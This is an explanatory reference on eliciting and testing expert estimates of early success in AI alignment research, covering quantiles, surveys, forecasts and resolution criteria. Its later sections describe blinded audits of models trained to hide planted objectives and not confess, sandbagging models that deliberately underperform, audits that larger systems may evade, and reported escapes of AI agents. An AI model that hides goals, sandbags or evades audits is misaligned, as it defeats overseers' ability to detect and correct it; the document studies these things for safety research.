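# Eliciting and testing expert estimates of early success in AI safety research

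## What the optimistic tail is and why it is asked about separately

Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers approach it in several ways. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so that a developer could look for a bad motive directly instead of waiting for bad conduct. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided, which becomes urgent once the systems are more capable than their supervisors. Nobody can calculate whether or when this research will succeed, so funders, AI companies and governments rely on expert judgement.

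As of late 2026, alignment remains unsolved. After a wave of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. There is still no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited.

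Experts who speak publicly about this usually give one number, often about failure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Franzen reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Only part of the remaining 90% or so is the chance that alignment research succeeds, because people could also survive without solving the alignment problem. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three outcomes. People "solve" the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, keep control, and can safely draw on the agents' main abilities. They "avoid" it if they never build such agents, and they "handle" it if they build them but can use them safely only for restricted work. Nobody can tell from Hubinger's figure how likely research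 success is, or how much of that probability falls in the next few years. No large published study appears to have asked alignment researchers for this information as a full distribution.

### Distributions, quantiles and tails

An expert's belief about when something will happen is a probability distribution over the possible dates, with some probability possibly left over for "never". A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the 10% quantile is the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened. The 50% quantile, or median, is the usual central estimate, a single number that summarizes the belief. The optimistic tail is the part of the distribution covering outcomes much better or earlier than the expert expects, by convention the best 10%.

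Two hypothetical experts both give 2036 as the median date for a tool that reliably detects deception from a model's internals. A survey that asked only for the median would show no difference between them, but Expert A puts 10% on 2028 or earlier, and Expert B puts 10% on 2032 or earlier. A funder has to decide now whether to prepare for the tool to arrive by the end of 2029, for instance by training a team and securing access agreements with AI companies, because the tool would sit unused without that preparation. If each expert's probability is spread evenly between the stated points, starting from the end of 2026, A gives the tool about a 15% chance of arriving in time and B about 5%. If the preparation costs a tenth of what it would be worth if the tool did arrive in time, the funder should prepare on A's view and wait on B's.

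Some beliefs have no median date. A third expert might think it 60% likely that the tool will never work, so their cumulative probability of success levels off at 40%, below the 50% needed for a median. That expert can still coherently put 10% on success in 2028 or earlier. A survey that asks for a median date would probably classify this expert as a pessimist, although they may be just as hopeful as A for a decision about 2029.

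The direction of good news depends on what the question measures. For an arrival date the optimistic tail is the lowest 10%, and for an amount of progress it is the highest 10%. The two are linked. Write *T* for the date on which progress first reaches some level *x*, and *X(t)* for the progress made by date *t*. As long as progress never slips back,

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*X(t)* ≥ *x*).

If the milestone is a tool that catches 95% of deliberately planted flaws, an expert who puts 10% on 2028 or earlier also believes that 95% is the 90% quantile of the tool's score by the end of 2028. This holds only if a tool that reaches a score keeps it, and in this field a tool that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. An interviewer who asks for "your 90% case" may get a very good result from one expert and a very late date from another. Asking for "a date so early that you see only a one-in-ten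 chance of meeting it" is clearer.

### Hope, narrow ranges and long shots

When an expert gives an early date, readers may suspect wishful thinking, and sometimes they are right. Optimism bias shifts a whole estimate towards the outcome the expert hopes for. Overprecision is a separate error, in which the expert gives too narrow a range, whichever side of it the truth falls on. Hypothetical numbers illustrate how each error changes a belief that was well-founded to begin with.

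| Belief about the arrival date | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded | 2030 | 2036 | 2055 |
| With optimism bias | 2027 | 2033 | 2052 |
| With overprecision | 2034 | 2036 | 2041 |
| With both | 2031 | 2033 | 2038 |

Optimism bias makes early success look too likely, while overprecision makes it look nearly impossible, so the two errors can offset each other in the optimistic tail. The expert in the last row makes both errors. Their 10% quantile is within a year of the well-founded one by accident, but their median is three years too early and their late end is seventeen years too early. An organiser who asked only for the 10% quantile would see nothing wrong. This is a good reason to ask for the median and the pessimistic end as well, even when only the early dates affect the decision.

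A justified belief in a small chance of great success is neither optimism bias nor overprecision. The expert in the first row gives a 90% chance that the result will *not* arrive by 2030. If such experts are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, about nine in ten of the results they give a 10% chance will fail to arrive in time. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence for or against bias. Over many questions, optimism bias makes results arrive after the stated median well over half the time, while overprecision makes too many results fall outside the stated range, at either end. A biased estimate needs shifting, and an overprecise one needs widening. The evidence that people's ranges are too narrow comes mostly from outside AI safety. If it carries over, experts may already give early success too little probability, and a funder who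 dismisses every early date as wishful thinking would make that error worse.

### Olah's picture of a full belief

The best-known graph of whole probability distributions in this field shows difficulty rather than dates. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, published it in 2023 under the heading "How Hard Is AI Safety?" It has three curves, one for each of three rival schools of thought, over an axis marked trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the Moon programme), P vs. NP (a famous open problem in theoretical computer science) and impossible. The height of each curve shows how much probability that school gives to each level of difficulty, and the optimistic tail is at the easy end.

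One curve represents the view at Anthropic, which the company had set out a few months earlier in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). That document treats every level of difficulty from very easy to impossible as plausible. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. The intermediate ones require a substantial scientific and engineering effort that can succeed, and in the pessimistic ones the problem is essentially unsolvable. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a verbal forecast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. This forecast shows roughly where the bulk of the institute's curve lies, but not whether the institute gives the steam-engine world a probability of 1% or 10%.

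Hubinger reproduced Olah's graph in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and used it to argue about how likely each level of difficulty is. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he wrote, the problem is in the trivial or steam-engine range and he expects them to manage. He still thought an Apollo-sized problem very possible, and was somewhat sceptical of anything as hard as P vs. NP. He kept weight on the harder levels because the good news so far came from easy versions of the problem. People could still check what models did by reading the transcripts, and the misaligned models that researchers had found were bad at hiding their misalignment.

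Hubinger accordingly cut his estimate of the chance that misalignment arising from the initial training on text would prove catastrophic, from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5% by late 2025. But this was the threat that had worried him least. He had given 20–25% to a different threat, that heavy training on long-running real-world tasks would produce agents that seek power, and he thought developers had not yet seriously encountered it.

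A commenter on the post disagreed that the hard parts remain untested, arguing that the way developers build today's systems has already shown that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, makes the related argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely today's observations are in an easy world than in a hard one. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. To the extent that this is right, good behaviour from current models should move the curve only a little. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against "trivial", but they are weaker evidence for choosing between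 the steam engine and Apollo, since one would expect detectable failures in either case.

There is also some dispute about what the axis measures. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, tries to attach person-years to the labels, using rough estimates generated largely by language models. It gives 15,000–30,000 for steam engine safety, about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo, and only 3,000–6,000 so far for P vs. NP, so the labels are not in order of effort. The post concludes that beyond Apollo the scale tracks the need for a conceptual shift that is hard to achieve by adding money and people. Its author guesses that alignment has had around 10,000 person-years and is 10–20% done, which would imply a total of 50,000–100,000, between the steam engine and Apollo. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the spectrum more finely, but that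 alone does not settle the unit. Two experts who both put 10% on "steam engine or easier" may mean different things by it, so it is safer to ask them about dated, checkable results.

### An easy problem and fast research

A curve over difficulty is only half of a belief about success. Carlsmith, in a later essay of the same series, separates the "problem profile", which nature sets, from the "competence profile", which is how well civilisation responds. The overall chance of avoiding failure comes from multiplying the probability of each problem profile by the chance of coping with it, and adding up. The same sum works for research success by a given date:

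P(success by *t*) = Σ P(difficulty *d*) × P(success by *t*, given *d*).

Very different beliefs can produce the same tail. Suppose Experts C and D both give a 10% chance of success by 2030, and both think success by then is 48% likely if the problem is easy. C thinks there is a 20% chance that the problem is easy, and only a 0.5% chance that researchers solve it in time if it is hard. D thinks there is only a 5% chance that it is easy, but an 8% chance that researchers solve it in time even if it is hard. Nearly all of C's 10% comes from the possibility that the problem is easy, while about three-quarters of D's comes from the possibility that researchers solve a hard problem in time.

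The distinction matters when evidence or funding changes. If new evidence rules out the easy world, C's estimate falls from 10% to 0.5%, while D's falls only to 8%. If extra funding doubles the chance of solving a hard problem and changes nothing else, C's estimate rises to 10.4% and D's to 17.6%. A funder who heard "10%" from both could not tell which of them had given a reason to spend.

The chance of success in the easy world should also stay below 100%. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, notes that the first steam-powered vehicle had no brakes, because no earlier steam device had needed them. Its author guesses at a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if the problem is easy and methods that work on weak systems carry over to superintelligence.

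D's kind of optimism has some recent support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is also about capabilities, and safety research may not speed up as much. Hubinger expects the hard parts of alignment to need a lot of human involvement when they come. Faster AI progress also means the safety work has to be done sooner. If an expert expected a result in 2036, its arrival in 2029 would fall in the optimistic tail of their estimate, but it could still be too late if the systems that need it arrive in 2028.

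## What experts have said so far about alignment research succeeding

Before interviewing anyone, an organiser would collect existing estimates and record the event, the deadline, any conditions, and whether the expert or a reporter chose the words. Most of the public numbers are about catastrophe. Statements about alignment research usually lack a probability or a date, and answers on prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus depend heavily on the wording of the question.

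### Two surveys of the field

The more recent survey dates from February 2026. Its organisers questioned people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

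The question mentions neither alignment research nor AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and was thinking of indirect routes such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be a bad future. Most respondents wanted more resources devoted to the danger of people using AI to seize power, which successful alignment research would not remove.

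AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, came closer to asking about research success. It surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). The researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They generally disagreed that alignment research is on track to solve alignment and that current research covers the plausible approaches well.

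We can't convert those ratings into probabilities, because a researcher who gives the field a 5% chance of success and one who gives it 40% can both disagree that it is "on track". The finding is therefore compatible with a lot of optimism among respondents or very little. The statement also has no deadline. Berg and colleagues at one point describe the result as doubt that researchers will solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human work, but respondents may have had another date in mind.

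The same researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, less so about getting AI to solve the problem, and least of all about theoretical work. A high rating could mean that a field is likely to produce a modest gain or that it has a small chance of producing a large one. Berg and colleagues suspect that the ratings reflect likely modest gains, because the favoured fields offer tangible, measurable short-term progress. If they are right, the ranking is a poor guide to where an exceptional success might come from. AE Studio also favours neglected approaches, so this interpretation suits its programme.

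In November 2020, LessWrong readers could enter the probability that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if the alignment community continued its work, and the probability if that work stopped at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the *AI 2027* scenario, entered 53% and 93%. A commenter calculated that this gave the community about a 43% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, since (93 − 53) / 93 ≈ 0.43. Kokotajlo replied that he had made the judgements quickly and might have made a silly mistake. Though now mainly of historical interest, the pair of questions was a better attempt at measuring the value of research than most that followed.

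In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term AI questions. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

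### What individual researchers said in 2026

The largest published change of mind came from David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate is conditional on alignment making no further progress, so the drop means he thinks either that the problem is easier than he used to believe or that existing methods already solve much of it. It doesn't indicate how likely he thinks a breakthrough is. The title of a later interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, puts his "p(doom)" at 5%, but that is a loose term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, which need not mean extinction.

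Garriga-Alonso gives no probability, but he explains why he expects developers to survive their failures. He thinks no new model will bring a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. Someone who agrees with him about the quality of the research but expects a sudden jump in capabilities could be much less hopeful.

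Others distinguish between today's models and later ones. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve safeguards step by step, but says they are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet superhuman. Hubinger, who also worries about later systems, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that it was "a pretty close call" whether to choose what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want on full reflection or what a median human would want. Neither man's view can be expressed as a single probability that alignment "works", because the answer depends on the generation of models.

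Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. A forecast would also need his probability that the political will appears and his estimate of the risk if it does not. Greenblatt also told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. That remark is more useful to an interviewer than the 7% figure because it compares a result with an earlier expectation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to build it without regulation.

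The most direct clash over whether alignment research will succeed came in August 2026, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they agreed to show how strongly they disagreed by how high they held their hands. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled high disagreement. Neither gave a number, so Irving could have meant a 30% chance of success or a 90% one.

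Some of the apparent disagreement between earlier statements and those made in the autumn may only reflect what each expert had seen. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) places the first escapes of AI agents inside OpenAI in May 2026 and the hacking of other companies in July. Dalrymple's January figure and the February survey came before these events.

### Christiano's figures and other people's versions of them

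Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. An estimate attributed to him that November comes closest to addressing whether alignment research will succeed. Introducing a podcast interview in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that "no single current approach has better than even odds" of letting people control superintelligence. The quoted words are the host's summary and should not be recorded in a dataset as a quotation from Christiano.

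Christiano's own figures are about risk and the speed of AI progress. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gave "all-things-considered" probabilities of catastrophic loss of control, and warned that they did not come from a model that produces precise or stable estimates. He spoke more loosely in his November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz added another figure when paraphrasing Christiano's message.

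| Figure | Event | Period and condition | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year from September 2026 | Christiano, in writing |
| 15% | The same | Three years from September 2026 | Christiano, in writing |
| "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 | Christiano, speaking to Patel |
| "significantly more than" 10% | AI takeover | The same year, if developers go full speed ahead | Christiano, speaking to Patel |
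| "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Superintelligence exists | The same year, if development does not slow | Christiano, speaking to Patel |
| 50% | Things end disastrously | No period given, if people press ahead as fast as they can | Mowshowitz, paraphrasing |
| No better than even | One current approach allows control of superintelligence | No period given | Patel, summarising |

Christiano put the one-year risk at 4% in September and, two months later, said it was "more like 10% than 1%". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the later answer as "about 10%", which would mean the estimate had more than doubled. But Christiano was probably choosing between orders of magnitude, and 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, since the midpoint is about 3.2%. Christiano may well have become more worried in between, but these two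 statements do not show it.

Patel's sentence about research also says less than it seems to. It puts a ceiling on each approach and no floor, so 45% and 5% would both fit. The chance that at least one approach works is a further question. If the separate chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

largest *pᵢ* ≤ P(at least one works) ≤ the sum of the *pᵢ*, or 1 if that is smaller.

If three approaches each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% if they all succeed or fail together, and 78% if they are independent. Someone could therefore accept Patel's summary and still be quite confident that at least one approach will succeed. But according to Patel, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research. That route may not be one of the current approaches.

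### From a risk to a chance of success

As with Hubinger's figure, the survey's 25% risk does not imply a 75% chance that alignment research succeeds. In general,

P(catastrophe) = P(success) × P(catastrophe, given success) + P(failure) × P(catastrophe, given failure).

Three hypothetical respondents could all give 25% and hold very different views of the research.

| | Risk if research succeeds | Risk if research fails | Implied chance of success |
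|---|---|---|---|
| Expert E | 5% | 90% | 76% |
| Expert F | 5% | 40% | 43% |
| Expert G | 10% | 30% | 25% |

Expert E thinks survival depends almost entirely on solving alignment. F and G expect the world to survive most failures to solve it, perhaps because governments stop the most dangerous projects or because AI systems are less inclined to seize power than feared. All three still see some risk from misuse or war even if alignment is solved. The February survey did not include questions about the risk if alignment research succeeds or if it fails, so nobody can infer a chance of research success from its median.

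Experts' estimates can disagree less than they seem to when they are about different kinds of catastrophe. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, while Hubinger has put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Shlegeris mostly accepts Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies a chance of extinction of about 9%, so the two may be close. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's guess includes extinction up to 300 years after the takeover.

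Experts who give the same number may also be estimating different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, the same as the survey's median, but it is unclear whether he and the median respondent had the same outcome in mind.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

The range from 5% to 95% in the February survey shows how much 59 people disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. Forecast dates make the difference easier to see. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and asked for the year by which it had a 50% chance of existing. Respondents' central estimates ran from 2027 to 2045, a span of 18 years. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave 2027 and 2195 as the 10% and 90% quantiles of his own forecast for superintelligence,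 so one person's uncertainty spanned 168 years. The two spans are not strictly comparable, because superintelligence is a more demanding event than AGI.

If someone mixes the experts' distributions with equal weight, the variance of the arrival date splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert + variance between the experts' means.

An organiser who collects one number per person learns something about how much experts disagree but nothing about how uncertain each expert is. Suppose ten experts all give 2036 as their median date for a deception detector, and each puts 10% on 2028 or earlier. Anyone who treated the earliest tenth of the medians as the optimistic tail would wrongly conclude that success by 2028 was impossible. One respondent with an unusually early median can cause the opposite error, making early success look more plausible than the group as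 a whole believes.

The February survey collected a little information about individual uncertainty. In an optional question, 48 of the 59 respondents also gave the year by which AGI had a 25% chance of existing. The median answer was 2030, compared with 2033 for the 50% year. This suggests that busy experts will give a second quantile if asked, but these quantiles are for when AGI will arrive. The organisers did not ask for similar estimates about alignment research.

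### Who answers, and what they are willing to say

People who think AGI is distant or harmless are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and so less likely to attend a summit on existential risk. A critic of the February survey estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and complained that attendees had received memos promoting one of the survey's eventual conclusions. One organiser accepted that the group was selected, but thought many people had answered before reading the memos. The effect of selection could be large. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. In the February survey, the middle half of the AGI dates ran from 2031 to 2036. Differences in definition and the two years between the surveys explain some,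 but probably not most, of that gap.

Differences in who responded had already made survey results confusing in 2021. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% for what should have been a narrower risk than existential catastrophe due to AI, for which another survey from around that time, with 75 respondents from overlapping organisations, found a median of only 10%. At least five of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, and their mean answer was 80%, whereas only one respondent to the other survey named MIRI as an employer. MIRI staff cannot account for the whole gap, because the median among Bensinger's respondents who named other employers was still 26%. The answer formats may also have contributed. The other survey offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer look normal, while Bensinger let people write in any number. Some of his respondents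 also knew that he was a pessimist, which may have affected their answers.

Social pressure can affect people even when they answer anonymously. One researcher recalled feeling odd about giving 65% in an anonymous 2020 survey to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. People who adjust their answers towards the views of their peers may also be wrong about those views. Most of the researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed did not expect AGI within five years but predicted that the community did.

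An expert's estimate can also depend on the audience. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said that if he were advising governments he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. These can both be sincere if one is his own impression and the other allows for the views of people who disagree with him. A commenter on the 2021 survey suggested that future organisers ask for the two kinds of estimate separately, and predicted that experts would differ less on the kind that takes other people's views into account.

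## Writing a question about a breakthrough that can be settled

If an expert predicts that researchers will "solve alignment by 2030", people could still disagree in 2031 about whether the prediction came true. A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Nobody can apply Carlsmith's definition of a solution until superintelligent agents exist, so an organiser has to choose something observable instead, such as a developer's announcement, a later poll of experts, a blinded technical test or the verdict of a panel of judges.

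### Announcements by a developer

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would try to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. NMorrison (2023) turned that goal into a Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The combined forecast was 1% in both September 2025 and June 2026, by which time 218 people had taken part.

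This figure is the estimated chance that OpenAI itself succeeds, its leaders believe the result, and they publicly claim success before the deadline. Someone could therefore think the chance of a breakthrough by mid-2027 is far above 1% and still agree with the forecast.

Two questions on Manifold, a play-money betting site, show how large the gap can be. Both are by Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk. One, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align…*, resolves "yes" only if OpenAI claims before 2030 that its existing methods would produce a safe superintelligence. Its leaders must also be 95% confident and must not contradict each other. Traders put the probability at 17% in April 2025 and 21% that September, though only 12 people had traded. The other, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align…*, is about whether OpenAI will admit after 2027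 that it has not yet solved the problem. Traders put this at 23% in July 2025.

Both questions resolve "no" if the leaders stay silent or openly disagree. The two prices therefore imply at least a 56% chance (100 − 21 − 23) that neither statement will be made clearly enough to count. The prices are from different months and thin markets, but if they are roughly right, forecasters would learn nothing about the state of alignment research from the most likely outcome.

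A company can also influence the answer. It might announce success early to reassure customers, or keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that aligning and controlling superintelligent systems "requires more technical work". If a senior leader repeated that in 2028 and no colleague objected, Tyre's second question would resolve "yes", whatever researchers had achieved elsewhere.

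### Polls of experts

A poll lets experts, rather than the developer, decide how the question is settled. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment…* (2025) predict what share of the experts will call the techniques available then sufficient. Their median forecast rose from 24% in January 2025 to 30% in March, 31% in July and 41% in September, then fell to 20% by June 2026. In July, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 16% to 52%. Only 37 people had forecast by June 2026, so a few changes of mind could account for much of the swing.

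The latest figure is a forecast of a share of experts, but it is easy to misread as a 20% chance that alignment techniques will be sufficient. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake with LEAP, its panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress. The organisers described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for 2030, and asked participants what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute's report and a post promoting it then presented these as the experts' probabilities that the scenarios would happen.

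Two hypothetical participants show why that matters. Expert H is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030. Expert I thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but H sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Expert I's view matters more to anyone interested in the most optimistic outcomes, but the published average can't distinguish it from H's.

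The words "best match" caused a second problem. The survey had no option below "slow", so a participant who expected even less progress would still have to choose it. After a reader pointed this out, a member of the institute's staff agreed that the percentages should not appear without the "best match" qualifier. One of the panel's forecasters had also misread the question, taking the percentage as the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Defenders of the survey thought the error made little practical difference, and they may be right. An organiser can still avoid the argument by asking separately for a probability and for a prediction of other people's answers.

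The choice of experts can also change the result. The 2026 survey *Community polls on alignment controversies II* had a panel of 15 "alignment researchers", including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. A narrower definition of the term might exclude both. A definition limited to people still working in the field would miss optimists who have left it, such as Garriga-Alonso. Wording matters too. One commenter on the survey said that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions.

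### Blinded technical tests

In a blinded test, one team plants hidden behaviours in AI models and a second team tries to find them without knowing what they are. This measures what auditors can do rather than what anyone believes, but small design choices have large effects on the score.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. An automated auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which collects the model's continuations of many varied texts and does not look inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those trained most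 effectively not to confess.

These scores are also generous, because the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an auditor scores only if its final report names the specific hidden preference, such as "preference for owls".

Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the benchmark can't measure the rate of false alarms. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used five models. Some were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately underperformed in tests, and the others were innocent decoys. Jordan and Joseph report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that with some methods the blinded team classified only one of the five correctly. Further training on a single worked example from the test restored a sandbagging model's full performance every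 time, but it also improved the innocent models, so it was much less useful for telling the two kinds apart.

Access to training data can also make a test too easy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which automated auditors used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. Without training data, the auditors found the root cause of one model's planted misalignment in 12% of runs with this tool, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, and almost never with other tools. But auditors who could search the model's initial training text often almost immediately found the documents used to plant the misalignment. A developer investigating misalignment that arose by accident would have no such documents to find.

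Even a well-designed test can give a false sense of safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that if auditors add the failures they uncover to those already known, they will overstate a system's true alignment whenever they miss any. If larger systems are better at evading audits, measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. More generally, precise criteria can miss the concept they are meant to capture. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet Metaculus's criteria for AGI would not be AGI in the question author's view.

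### Judges

Someone still has to decide whether an auditor's report names the right objective, and for vaguer achievements the answer may depend entirely on a judge. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* required a result as important to alignment as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was to deep learning. Its creator listed examples, admitted that the standard was subjective and promised not to bet. The question would also resolve "no" if OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI did so in May 2024, so the question resolved "no" two and a half years before its deadline.

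The difficulty remains even when a question names its judge in advance. A commenter on Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* asked whether Yudkowsky's list of the core technical challenges would count, or OpenAI's, and was told Yudkowsky's would. The commenter then suggested that the question might already resolve "no", since OpenAI was going in a different direction. When there is a single judge, forecasters are largely predicting whether that person will change their mind.

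A panel works better if its members practise on sample cases before the real evidence arrives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with an automated judge. Two of them graded 22 audit reports by hand, adjusted the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, then froze the instructions for the remaining reports. A human panel could do the same, with an odd number of members deciding by majority vote.

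### The example question

A blinded test with a small panel to score the reports is the best of these options for interpretability. The rest of this reference uses the following example:

> By the end of 2028, in a blinded outside test, will auditors using interpretability tools find the planted hidden objective in at least 90% of 20 or more frontier-scale models, with false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean ones?

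This question is narrower and easier to check than Amodei's related goal for 2027, interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model. The short version still leaves a lot undefined, so an organiser would add rules like these.

| Term | Rule | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | The organisers are independent of the models' developers and the tools' makers | A company grades its own tool |
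| Blinded | Auditors don't know which models are clean, or how many | Auditors assume that every model is hiding something |
| Frontier-scale | Each model is at least as capable as a leading developer's flagship from 18 months before the test | Success comes only on small or old models |
| Planted objective | Organisers use at least ten objectives and two training methods, and train the models not to confess | All the targets are easy |
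| Clean models | There are at least 20, each with a similar amount of harmless extra training | Auditors merely detect that someone has retrained a model |
| Find | The auditors give one final answer per model, and it names the specific objective | Vague or multiple guesses score |
| Interpretability tools | At least one tool reads or alters the model's internal activity. Auditors may also talk to the model but can't see its training data | Auditors search for the planted documents |
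| Test | Organisers register it publicly before it starts, and each set of tools gets one attempt a year | Teams publish only their lucky results |

A second team without interpretability tools should audit the same models for comparison. Its score would not affect the answer to the question, but AuditBench suggests that auditors may succeed mostly by talking to the models rather than by using the tools.

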